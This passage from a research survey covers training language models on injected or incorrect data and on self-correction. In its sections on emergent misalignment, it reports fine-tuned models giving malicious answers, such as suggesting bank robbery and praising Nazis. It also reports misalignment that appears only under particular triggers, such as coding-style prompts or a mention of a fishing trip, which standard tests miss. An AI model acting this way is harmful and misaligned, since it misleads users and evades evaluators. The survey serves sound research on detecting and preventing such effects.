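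The final MMLU score is also below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost its knowledge would score about 25%, so LLaMA 2 must still have been able to identify many correct answers in order to avoid them. When asked whom a sick person should visit, it chose an engineer over a doctor and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Cho describes this as deliberate lying. The scores show that the model learned to avoid correct answers, even in subjects that the training data mostly didn't cover, but they can't show that it intended to deceive.

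LLaMA 1, which was weaker to begin with, ended at 26.5 on MMLU, about the level of guessing. Cho concludes that better models are more sensitive to false data, although two models are thin evidence. The damage also varied widely between tests. On ARC, which also covers science, false data lowered the model's score by only 8 points.

Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on correct answers. Most scores recovered substantially, but they stayed below those of a model trained only on correct answers.

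### How much bad data GPT-4o tolerated

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples from programming, finance, health or law. The wrong answers in the training data were either obviously wrong, such as the claim that home insurance never covers fire, or subtly wrong, such as the claim that American patents still go to the first inventor instead of the first to file. A language model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same domain. The table gives the percentage rated poor or dangerous, calculated from the published counts.

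| Domain and type of error | 10% correct | 25% correct | 50% correct | 75% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, obvious | 49 | 29 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Finance, obvious | 85 | 58 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, subtle | 67 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Health, obvious | 77 | 56 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Health, subtle | 84 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law, obvious | 90 | 41 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Law, subtle | 85 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

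With 90% correct data, no model gave more than 3% poor or dangerous answers, and GPT-4o gave 4% in programming before any fine-tuning. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that even 10% to 25% incorrect data badly damages performance.

The share of excellent answers fell sharply. In finance, it fell from 89% before training to 16% after training on data that was 90% correct. But Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data. Their "100% correct" result comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the style of the training answers, rather than the errors, could have caused the drop.

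They also asked questions unrelated to the training domain and measured how often the answers were harmful:

| Domain and type of error | 10% correct | 25% correct | 50% correct or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, obvious | 22.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Finance, subtle | 38.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Law, obvious | 29.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Law, subtle | 46.5 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits the figures for health because the published ones are identical to those for finance, apparently by mistake. In finance and law, subtle errors did more harm outside the domain than obvious ones when 90% of the data was wrong, but less when 75% was wrong.

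### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues had discovered this second kind of harm earlier in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. For example, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained this way also scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, well below the original model. Training on secure code had no such effect.

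Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a model on ordinary bad advice also makes it misaligned. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, one with an obvious error and one with a subtle error. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and tested each resulting model on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

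Training on any of the sets of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code, while none of the sets of correct answers had this effect. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank as a quick way to make money. Subtle errors were slightly more harmful than obvious ones, which is a reason for caution about fine-tuning on nearly correct answers.

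Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were incorrect in health, but only at 75% in programming. Ouyang and colleagues saw no misalignment in finance or law with half the data wrong, so there is no single safe share of incorrect answers.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. Misalignment also appeared in several domains. The reward is only a number, so the model can't have picked up malice from the wording of another model's answers.

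### A bad character or a nearby question?

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

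"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including some who give bad advice. On this account, training on wrong answers makes such a character more prominent because that is an easy way to lower the loss, and the character's other habits come with it. However, the toxic persona feature doesn't account for every kind of bad answer. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

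In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening one of these features made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination, among other themes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the relevant internal directions exist before any harmful fine-tuning.

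*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. The researchers used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The less similar the question, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

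Training examples written as code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than examples with the same content written as advice. This effect of format may partly explain why wrong code did less harm than wrong advice in the other experiments.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A feature for bad characters could drive the behavior, while similarity to the training data determines how strongly a question activates it. But Li and colleagues provide good evidence against a complete change of character, because such a change should affect questions unlike the training data as much as similar ones.

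### Repair that can hide the problem

Emergent misalignment is easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further with 35 updates of four correct examples each. Secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the original flaw partly survived.

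Dubiński and colleagues found that the broader misalignment can also persist. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but 22.3% were when they told it to write its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. With the same instruction, the share was only 0.41% for a model trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

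A model can score zero for misalignment on standard questions, as Ouyang and colleagues report for training data that is at least half correct, and still be misaligned in certain contexts. A developer who knows what the flawed data looked like can test for this, but one who doesn't is unlikely to guess the right prompt.

### Asking for the flaw

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests the insecure code is not harmful in itself. They kept the same answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. The misalignment disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues later repeated this with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% when the questions were worded like the teaching requests. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% with that wording.

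Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds an instruction asking for the flaw to every training prompt, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer a probability of 0.01. The loss on that answer is 4.61, and fine-tuning on it changes the model a good deal. If an instruction to answer wrongly raises the probability to 0.6, the loss is only 0.51. The model already tends to give the wrong answer when instructed to, so training with the instruction is less likely to change how it behaves without the instruction.

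Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and it greatly reduced the effect on all three. The models still learned the narrow flaw, though, and wrote insecure code even without the instruction. An instruction probably has to describe a specific flaw to keep models from learning it.

The meaning of the instruction matters in inoculation prompting. A meaningless string didn't work, and neither did a similar sentence that left out the flaw. Random strings did work in negative-aware training, where good and bad attempts have different labels. In inoculation prompting, every example may have the same instruction, and the instruction helps only if the model already understands it.

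Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programs that pass the one test shown in the prompt but fail on other inputs. When the training prompts explicitly asked for that kind of program, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than when it was trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried made the model better than it had been before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The model could still learn to follow instructions and write valid code from those examples.

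The method has several reported limits. The developer must know the flaw in advance, which is a problem with unfiltered data but not with errors the developer chose to inject. The instruction is sensitive to wording. In one test, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. Protection may also weaken with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

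In the experiment closest to injected errors, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. When they used that instruction again in testing, 21.6% of answers to the standard open-ended questions were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The instruction asked only for wrong trivia answers, so the misalignment had spread beyond the requested flaw.

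### Rejected answers are not imitated

In all of these experiments except the one with o3-mini, the model learned to reproduce the flawed answers. SeaPO and RISE instead train the model to make flawed answers less likely. If the process also works in reverse, a model trained against bad medical advice might become better behaved in other ways.

There appears to be no published test of whether preference training on injected errors causes emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues evaluated SeaPO on six standard benchmarks, which don't measure malicious behavior. SeaPO raised TruthfulQA scores, whereas emergent misalignment lowered them, but this is only weak evidence that SeaPO avoids the problem. A proper test would ask a model the same open-ended questions before and after the training, including versions worded like the training prompts.

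Preference training can do harm even when the model doesn't imitate flawed answers. Razin and colleagues found that displacement made a model comply with unsafe requests it had previously refused.

Some methods in earlier sections also train models to imitate wrong answers or reward them for giving wrong answers. PNS rewards its error-producing model for being wrong, much as Wang and colleagues did with o3-mini, and ICD fine-tunes its weak model on falsehoods. Those models may well be misaligned, but users never receive their answers directly. Mistake tuning and negative-aware training carry more risk, because the model that learns the wrong answers is the one people use. Their labels work somewhat like an inoculation prompt, so the model could still be misaligned when prompted with the "incorrect" label.

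### Why imitation helped with reasoning traces

Models trained on incorrect reasoning traces improved at mathematics nearly as much as models trained on correct ones, probably in part because many steps in the incorrect traces were sound. But a short answer that says insurance never covers fire contains nothing else for a model to learn, and FACO's false explanations support the wrong option throughout.

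Length doesn't protect a model by itself, however, since the deliberately flawed solutions that Chandra and colleagues used were full solutions too. It seems to matter whether the writer was trying to be right:

| Training text | Was the writer trying to be right? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model's failed attempts at mathematics problems (Yu and colleagues) | Yes | About 95% of the improvement from correct traces |
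| Solutions with invented formulas (Chandra and colleagues) | No | Lower MATH score than before training |
| People's wrong answers to mathematics questions (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Under 1% misaligned |
| GPT-4o's deliberately wrong answers, including mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | No | Broad misalignment |

The result for wrong answers written by people is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only models that still wrote coherently. In this experiment, incoherence and misalignment appeared together after five to ten updates, so the coherent models may have had very little training. Correct human answers also had almost the same effect as wrong ones.

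Honest and deliberate errors may affect a model differently because of what it can already answer. If it can produce the correct answers, it can imitate deliberately wrong ones by avoiding whatever is right. LLaMA 2 seems to have learned that pattern from FACO. Honest errors mostly come from problems that are too hard, and a model can't learn to avoid an answer it can't find. Before training, Yu and colleagues' model solved only 13.1% of the problems whose incorrect solutions it then imitated. Ouyang and colleagues started with a model that already answered at least 96% of their questions acceptably, so imitation could improve it only slightly but could make it much worse.

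Training on wrong mathematics answers caused about as much misalignment as training on wrong health advice, although wrong mathematics answers rarely hurt anyone. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment with data that contained no errors, only odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These datasets may have the same effect because they all contain answers a normal assistant wouldn't give unless someone asked for them. By contrast, an honest but failed attempt at a hard problem is normal for an assistant.

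Written reasoning may also help by explaining the error. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen3-32B's deliberately wrong trivia answers, again with an instruction to answer incorrectly. When they repeated the instruction in testing, 18.4% of answers were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning that mentioned the user's request for a wrong answer. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, the figure was 6.3%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on training on the reasoning itself.

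The two groups of experiments also measured different things. The gains from incorrect traces are benchmark scores, mostly in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and those scores can stay high in a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Its TruthfulQA score didn't fall, and it answered the usual open-ended questions normally. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on incorrect traces could have a similar problem that mathematics tests would not detect. Testing them on open-ended questions would take little work.

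## Whether injected errors teach a model to catch its own

Injected errors are useful only if what a model learns from them carries over to errors it makes itself. There is good reason to doubt this, because a rule, a person or a prompted model chose each error and its location, and the model being trained may spot these errors in ways that don't work on its own mistakes. The concern applies even to RISE, where a model edits its own solutions, because it makes each error on request at a step it had just done correctly.

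Catching an error is also different from avoiding one. SeaPO and RISE make flawed responses less likely, and their benchmark gains don't require the model to notice that it has gone wrong. A direct test would be to train a model to catch injected errors and then check whether it catches errors that nobody injected.

### Multiplication and Sudoku

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on injected errors teaches it to catch its own. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A driving program trained only on good driving doesn't learn how to return to the middle of the lane once it drifts, so engineers randomly shift the camera view during training and teach the program to steer back.

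Researchers fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. The other trained on a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four injected errors.

Their example is 1234 × 5678. The solution multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, then adds up the results. The first addition is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. With an injected error, that line becomes three:

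| Text | Does the loss include it? |
|---|---|
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | No |
| Ah! I made a mistake | Yes |
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | Yes |

The solution then continues normally to 7,006,652. As in LeMa, the model reads the wrong step but doesn't learn to write it.

Wu and colleagues tried to make the injected errors realistic by studying the mistakes that fine-tuned models made and writing a program to imitate them with six types of error, such as a wrong digit or a wrong carry. Half of the errors it injects into additions are carry errors. To make one, the program finds a column that adds up to 9 or 10 and swaps one total for the other. In this example, only the ten-thousands column qualifies, because 8 plus a carried 1 is 9. Every carry error here therefore gives 106,252, so the program produces that number at least half the time.

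They also checked how often the program could reproduce the models' real errors. For each model they collected 100 multiplication solutions with a mistake, cut each one off just before the mistake, and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the next step. The model's exact error was among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

In the test, solutions were cut off just after the first error and the model continued from there. The error counted as recognized if the model's next line announced a mistake, and as corrected if the model also got the line after that right.

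| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The "own" errors come from the version of each model that was trained only on correct solutions. That version is similar to the tested model but not identical, so its errors may be a little easier to catch than the tested model's own.

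Training on injected errors also did little for accuracy, raising multiplication scores by less than five points. On Sudoku, it raised scores by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but not at all for gemma-3. Wu and colleagues had added Sudoku to test whether models failed to catch their own multiplication errors because checking a calculation is about as hard as doing it. Checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen2.5 recognized even fewer of its own errors on Sudoku than in multiplication.

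### Why coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to correct injected errors but not the errors it tends to make in a particular context. Their coverage figures show that the program can produce the same wrong number as the model if it makes 10,000 tries at the step where the model errs. During training, the program injects far fewer than 10,000 errors at any step, and it chooses steps at random, regardless of which are difficult for the model.

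Which steps contain the injected errors probably matters a good deal. Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions alone. Each problem has seven calculations, so if mistakes are independent, the model gets about 98.8% of individual calculations right. Nearly all injected errors are therefore in steps the model can do, and it can spot them by redoing the calculation and comparing the result with what is written.

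That strategy often fails on the model's own errors. If the model reads 106,252 at a step where it would normally write 96,252, it redoes the sum, gets a different number, and reports a mistake. But if the model itself makes this carry error 70% of the time, redoing the sum will confirm the wrong answer just as often.

This explanation goes beyond what Wu and colleagues tested, but it fits another of their findings. A model sometimes marked a step as wrong and then wrote the same step again. They say models almost always did this when they recognized an error but didn't correct it. The one figure they give is lower, with Qwen2.5 repeating the original error in 25% of the multiplication cases it failed to correct. They suggest that the model may have learned to check a step without learning to use the result. Neither random sampling nor a heavier weight on the correction lines made much difference.

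The evidence has gaps. The largest drop, from 94% to 8%, is on Sudoku, but Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication. The models are also tiny by current standards. However, gemma-3 dropped from 83% to 20% even with 99% coverage, so good coverage doesn't guarantee success. The result also doesn't show that supervised training can never teach error correction, since Ye and colleagues' small models learned it from retractions in their pretraining data.

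Wu and colleagues also tried prompting a language model to write the errors, as SeaPO does. The model often wrote that it was making a mistake, or made one that no model would make naturally.

### A model's own errors go out of date

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that supervised training on a model's own errors isn't enough to teach the model to catch them. They collected wrong answers to MATH problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them with correct ones, and fine-tuned the same model to produce the correct answer after reading the wrong one.

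As training went on, the model got better at correcting the answers collected at the start but worse at correcting those it was now producing. Fine-tuning had changed the mistakes it made, so even genuine errors collected earlier were no longer representative.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts instead. The model answers, is told that its answer might contain an error, and answers again. The table shows Gemini 1.0 Pro's programming results. The first column gives the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini repaired, and the other columns cover its own attempts at HumanEval.

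| Training | Other model's programs repaired | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Supervised pairs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Supervised training did almost as well as SCoRe on the other model's programs, but when the supervised model revised its own programs, its second attempts were worse than its first. A test that used only supplied errors would not have shown this difference.

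Fresh errors alone don't solve the problem, because reinforcement learning has an easy way out. The model can earn the same reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse. To prevent it, SCoRe first trains the second answer while holding the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus for the second answer of

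$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha=2$, fixing a wrong answer earns an extra 2 points, spoiling a correct one costs 2, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

On MATH, SCoRe raised the change in accuracy between attempts from −11.2 points to +4.4. Most of that improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers, which the model did on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The programming result is more convincing evidence of error correction, since that share rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

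Newer papers report the same difficulty. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that error data prepared in advance stops matching the model's errors as they change, so it simulates errors within the training loop. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on verified corrections that follow an error. The models became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but when they had to continue from the error themselves, they reached the right answer less often than models trained without the corrections. This is a pilot result, with data from only 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other, but it shows that a model can learn what corrections look like without using them to recover from errors.

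### Reinforcement learning from a flawed start

Failure-prefix conditioning gives a model the start of one of its own wrong answers and rewards it for recovering. Developers can do the same with injected errors. The model has to correct the error itself, so it practices corrections it can produce.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to safety in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, using a method called RECAP. For harmful requests, they started the model's reasoning with unsafe reasoning from a less careful model. For harmless requests, they started it with reasoning from a model that refuses too much. They trained the model only on the text after this opening, and left about half of the safety prompts unaltered.

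The table gives scores for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled version of Llama. Ordinary training used the same prompts and a variant of GRPO, without flawed openings.

| Test | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with unsafe reasoning inserted | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 78.0 | 91.9 |
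| MATH-500 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The jailbreak result is the best evidence in this field that training on injected errors can carry over to a model's own, because nobody inserted any reasoning in that test and the model had to deal with whatever reasoning the disguised request led it to. The model also became more helpful on harmless requests, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. The flaw was essential, because when Peng and colleagues started the model off with safe reasoning instead, it ended up less safe than with ordinary training.

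Safety may be an unusually favorable case, however. The model usually knows that a request is harmful, so it can recover by judging the request again, without finding the step that went wrong. To fix a carry error in arithmetic, it has to find the faulty step. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it's an open question which flawed traces would help in mathematics, where many paths lead to right and wrong answers.

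In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether injected errors teach a model to catch its own. They had GPT-4o-mini write a first step with one error for problems from MATH, either a calculation error or a reasoning error such as a misapplied rule. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to finish the solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

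| Training | Clean problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| GRPO without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| GRPO with calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| GRPO with reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| GRPO with both | 41% | 24% |

The gain from 19% to 24% could easily be due to chance, because each test had only 100 problems and each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Amjith and colleagues call the gain substantial in their abstract but later acknowledge that the error bars overlap.

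The clean problems are more relevant to the model's own errors because they contained no inserted ones, so any mistake the model had to catch was its own. If training on flawed steps had taught it to catch these mistakes, it should have solved more of the clean problems than the model trained without flawed steps, but both solved 41%.

The training was also short, at 150 updates, and used only two answers per problem. At a success rate of 20%, only 32% of such pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so about two-thirds of the pairs with flawed steps would have taught the model nothing. A longer run with more answers per problem might do better.

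*Pigeonholing* (2026) found larger gains from training with synthetic errors. When the conversation already contained wrong answers attributed to the model, accuracy was 43% higher in relative terms than after the same reinforcement learning without errors, and 34% higher with DPO. But the paper reports that these gains didn't necessarily help models correct themselves over several turns. Wu and colleagues found something similar with a different training method.

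### What models can do without this training

Some models recover from injected errors with no special training, so a high recovery rate is less impressive. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a number, an operation or a phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems solved.

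| Model | No error | Injected error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

In one problem, Eliza earns overtime pay at 1.2 times her usual rate of $10 an hour. The altered solution used 1.5 and got $15. Llama 3.3 70B then pointed out that the problem gives a rate of 1.2 and changed the figure to $12. This error is easy to catch because the right number is still in the question. Silver and colleagues warn that errors from another model may make recovery artificially easy.

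The two models that recovered best, R1 and QwQ, are reasoning models, which learn largely through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Skill at correcting errors may therefore transfer better from a model's own errors to injected ones than the reverse. R1 is also far larger than the rest, with 671 billion parameters, so size could explain part of its lead, though QwQ beat two models more than twice its size.

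### Bugs that people planted

The evidence from programming is more favorable to injected errors, at least when the model is reviewing code rather than continuing its own reasoning. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a GPT-4 model at OpenAI to write critiques of code. They paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. To make the bugs harder to find, the programmers had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three tries. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train the new critic with reinforcement learning.

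The critic, CriticGPT, also worked on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made unprompted and a human rater had caught. People preferred its critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. In an automated evaluation, a critic that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug.

Planted bugs seem to have helped mainly by making human feedback more reliable. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. The critic therefore learned from better labels, which is a different benefit from practice on realistic errors. Methods with an automatic checker already have reliable labels, so planted bugs would help them less.

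Even here, the mismatch between planted and natural bugs did some harm, because CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues list this mismatch as a key limitation and suggest training models to insert subtle, more typical bugs.

The natural bugs were also a sample that favored the critic, because a person had already found each of them. Another test avoids this problem by using ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. McAleese and colleagues selected the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In 24% of these, a second person who saw the critique agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second raters who saw no critique marked "flawless" answers down this far only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic somewhat, since the 24% covers only answers it had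 flagged, but it shows that the critic found real errors nobody had planted.

### Models that plant and repair bugs

In self-play, one model both creates the bugs and repairs them, so the bugs can change as the model improves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way at Meta. In one role it breaks a working program and weakens the program's tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. In the other role it sees the original requirements of those tests and has to repair the program. If a fraction $s$ of repair attempts succeed, the reward for planting the bug is

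$$r_{\text{inject}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug is invalid}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bug that the model repairs in two of eight attempts scores 0.55, and one it repairs in six of eight scores −0.35. The highest-scoring bugs are therefore difficult but not impossible for the model to repair.

The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. These gains were larger than those from reinforcement learning on problems that people had described and written tests for. Training on planted bugs evidently helped the model repair natural ones, although people, not the model, had made the natural bugs.

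How the model planted the bugs also mattered. When simply asked for a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and these gave the worst results. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes worked best. A model that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept producing new ones, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that a fixed set of errors goes out of date. The reward for difficulty made almost no difference, so the advantage of producing new bugs probably comes from the bugs changing along with the model and from what the model learns by planting them.

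Self-play also included some of the model's own errors. If a repair failed, the half-repaired program became a new problem to solve. The model made these mistakes while trying to succeed, and comparing self-play with and without them would show what they add. The ablations in the main paper don't include that comparison.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) got much less from this kind of self-play. Its version started from 101 software problems and raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to only 29.1%. One likely reason is that the model's repair attempts on the same bug usually all failed or all succeeded, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. This happened with 79% of the bugs in a separate check of 63 planted bugs, with four attempts each. The model failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three. A stronger model could repair 17 of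 the 47.

Liang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on the stronger model's repairs before continuing with reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 31.7%. Adding those repairs to ordinary self-play gave 29.9%, so choosing suitable bugs seems to help too. But as with LeMa, part of the gain comes from a stronger model rather than the errors.

### A judge that learned the generated errors best

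*Learning to Prefer Reliably* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) directly compares generated and natural errors. The researchers trained models to judge which of two descriptions better captures the emotions in a video. In the original data, people had chosen between two existing descriptions. Huang and colleagues added pairs in which a language model had changed one detail of the preferred description, such as changing a tone of "criticism or concern" to one of "empathy or reassurance".

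The table compares training on the original pairs alone with training on both kinds. Scores are weighted F1, which here works much like accuracy.

| Model | Test pairs | Original pairs only | With generated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Original | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Generated errors | 75.0 | 83.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6-8B | Original | 60.7 | 73.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6-8B | Generated errors | 69.1 | 86.1 |

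Qwen3-Omni gained 8.9 points on generated errors but 1.3 on original pairs. The same procedure generated the training and test errors, so some of the larger gain may come from learning how the editing model writes. People's choices between two natural descriptions are also less clear-cut, which limits how much any training could help.

MiniCPM's gain of 13.2 points on original pairs, an apparent exception to this pattern, disappeared on the official test sets. The model scored 86.0 and 65.9 there with generated errors, and 86.8 and 65.9 without them. Qwen3-Omni kept its small advantage on those sets, at 1.3 and 1.1 points. Injected errors can therefore help a judge slightly with natural errors, but much less than its score on injected errors suggests.

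### An experiment that could settle it

These studies differ in both training method and source of errors. The clearest failures used supervised training, while the clearest successes used reinforcement learning. Some studies used injected errors, and others used the model's own. To separate the effects of these two differences, an experiment would need to test all four combinations, with errors that look the same.

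Multiplication would be a good task for testing this. The experimenters could collect wrong carries that a model makes on its own, then inject wrong carries into similar problems that it reliably gets right. The two sets of errors would then look alike and differ only in how likely the model was to make them.

| | Injected error | Own error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | The model learns to write a supplied correction after an error it wouldn't make | The model learns to write a supplied correction after an error it does make |
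| Reinforcement learning | The model continues from an error it wouldn't make and earns a reward for the right answer | The model continues from an error it does make and earns a reward for the right answer |

All four groups should start from the same model and train on equal numbers of problems and errors. The test should use errors that each model makes after training, because it may no longer make its earlier ones. The test should also measure recovery before training, accuracy on problems with no inserted error, and how often the model "corrects" a step that was right.

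If the source of the errors is what matters, the right-hand column should do better under both kinds of training. If supervised training is the problem, the bottom row should do better with both kinds of error. Injected errors might also work under reinforcement learning and fail under supervised training, which would reconcile RECAP with Wu and colleagues' results.

The own-error groups also need a version in which the experimenters collect new errors every few hundred updates. Otherwise, a poor result could mean only that the model no longer makes the errors it was trained on. The tests also have to be larger than Amjith and colleagues'. Detecting a difference as small as 19% against 24% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,000 problems per group, which is easy when a program can write and check the problems.

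## What the gains on benchmarks measure

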